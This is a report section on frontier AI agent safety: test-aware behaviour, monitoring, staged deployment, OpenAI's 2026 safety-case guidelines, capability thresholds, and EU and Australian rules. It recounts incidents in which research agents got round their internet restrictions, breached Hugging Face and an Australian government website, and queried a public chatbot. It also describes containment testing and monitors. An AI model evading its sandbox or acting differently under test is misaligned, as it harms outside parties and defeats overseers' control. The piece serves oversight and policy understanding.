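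Finally, an AI model, unlike a steel beam, may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers track such changes in behaviour and set thresholds for blocking a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found that monitoring becomes harder as its models grow more capable.

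A detection probability measured on one model may therefore be too high for its successor. The developer has to test the monitor again with each new model, even if the monitor and the agent's tasks stay the same.

### The case for gradual deployment

OpenAI's experience with the long-running model is good evidence for releasing agents in steps. The company argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that test conditions will never perfectly match real ones. Limited use revealed the model's failures while the company could still withdraw it. OpenAI reports that when a model improved on tests based on those failures, it also behaved more safely in use, but the company gives no figures.

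An owner can limit an agent's permissions as well as its number of users. For example, a company might first let an agent draft emails for an employee to send, then let it message colleagues, and only later let it write to customers. During the first stage, the company sees how the agent handles real requests, and a bad draft harms nobody if the employee catches it. The company can measure how often employees have to correct the drafts and decide beforehand how low that rate must be before the agent moves to the next stage. However, the first stage does not show how the agent responds to replies from outsiders.

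Gradual deployment reduces risk only if the limits work. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were supposed to have no internet access, but this restriction failed and people who had not agreed to take part in the test were harmed. The same objection applies to re-testing, because the harm in this case came from an evaluation. Developers may have to monitor tests of capable agents as closely as they monitor real use.

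Withdrawal also has to be quick and complete. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July but did not report until 23 July that all workloads using that family of research models had stopped. It halted all training and use of the model at issue on 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. The company is now developing tools to find and stop evaluations throughout its systems. Like other fallbacks, these tools need testing, including a measurement of how long a full shutdown takes.

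### What developers and rules now ask for

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases for frontier AI training, meaning the training of the most advanced models. The Indian Express explains that they cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The guidelines are based on three kinds of protection:

- Alignment training aims to make the model act as its developers intend. Developers should check training tasks for flaws and avoid rewarding a model that exploits them.
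- Containment keeps the model inside its sandbox. Developers should let versions of the model attack the sandbox under controlled conditions, and close any gaps they find.
- Monitoring should detect harmful actions as they happen, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run. Developers should also store records in a form that nobody can alter later.

The guidelines do not cover use of the model after training, either inside the company or by customers. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Since a safety case holds only for its stated use, an argument about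 training would not be enough for deployment.

By November, OpenAI had extended its own requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development into sandboxed research, internal use and external release, with a safety review between stages. The company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and most other deployments. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to continually test the containment. During training and before deployment, it also checks how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. These checks address several weaknesses that the 2026 incidents exposed, but OpenAI sets the criteria and conducts most of the reviews itself.

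Developers have also slowed their work. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other companies were applying comparable standards.

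On 30 November OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds. Before crossing one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether the developer can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity* (how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other evaluations.

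An advantage of perplexity is that developers could fix a number in advance. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to work with other agents. Perplexity measures text prediction, so it might not have distinguished the two models. The "other evaluations" would have to include long tasks, where current tests are weakest. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

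In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety provisions apply to the most capable models, those that could pose what the Act calls systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, describes how the company's practices align with the code and with a Californian law on frontier AI. Under the framework, OpenAI's risk assessments cover models it has released to outside users, but they cover internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. This limit matters because the Hugging Face and Australian incidents both happened during internal training or evaluation, before any release that would normally prompt an assessment.

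Australia has concentrated on notification. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The company has also promised a task force with independent Australian experts to improve how it notifies and works with the government, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.
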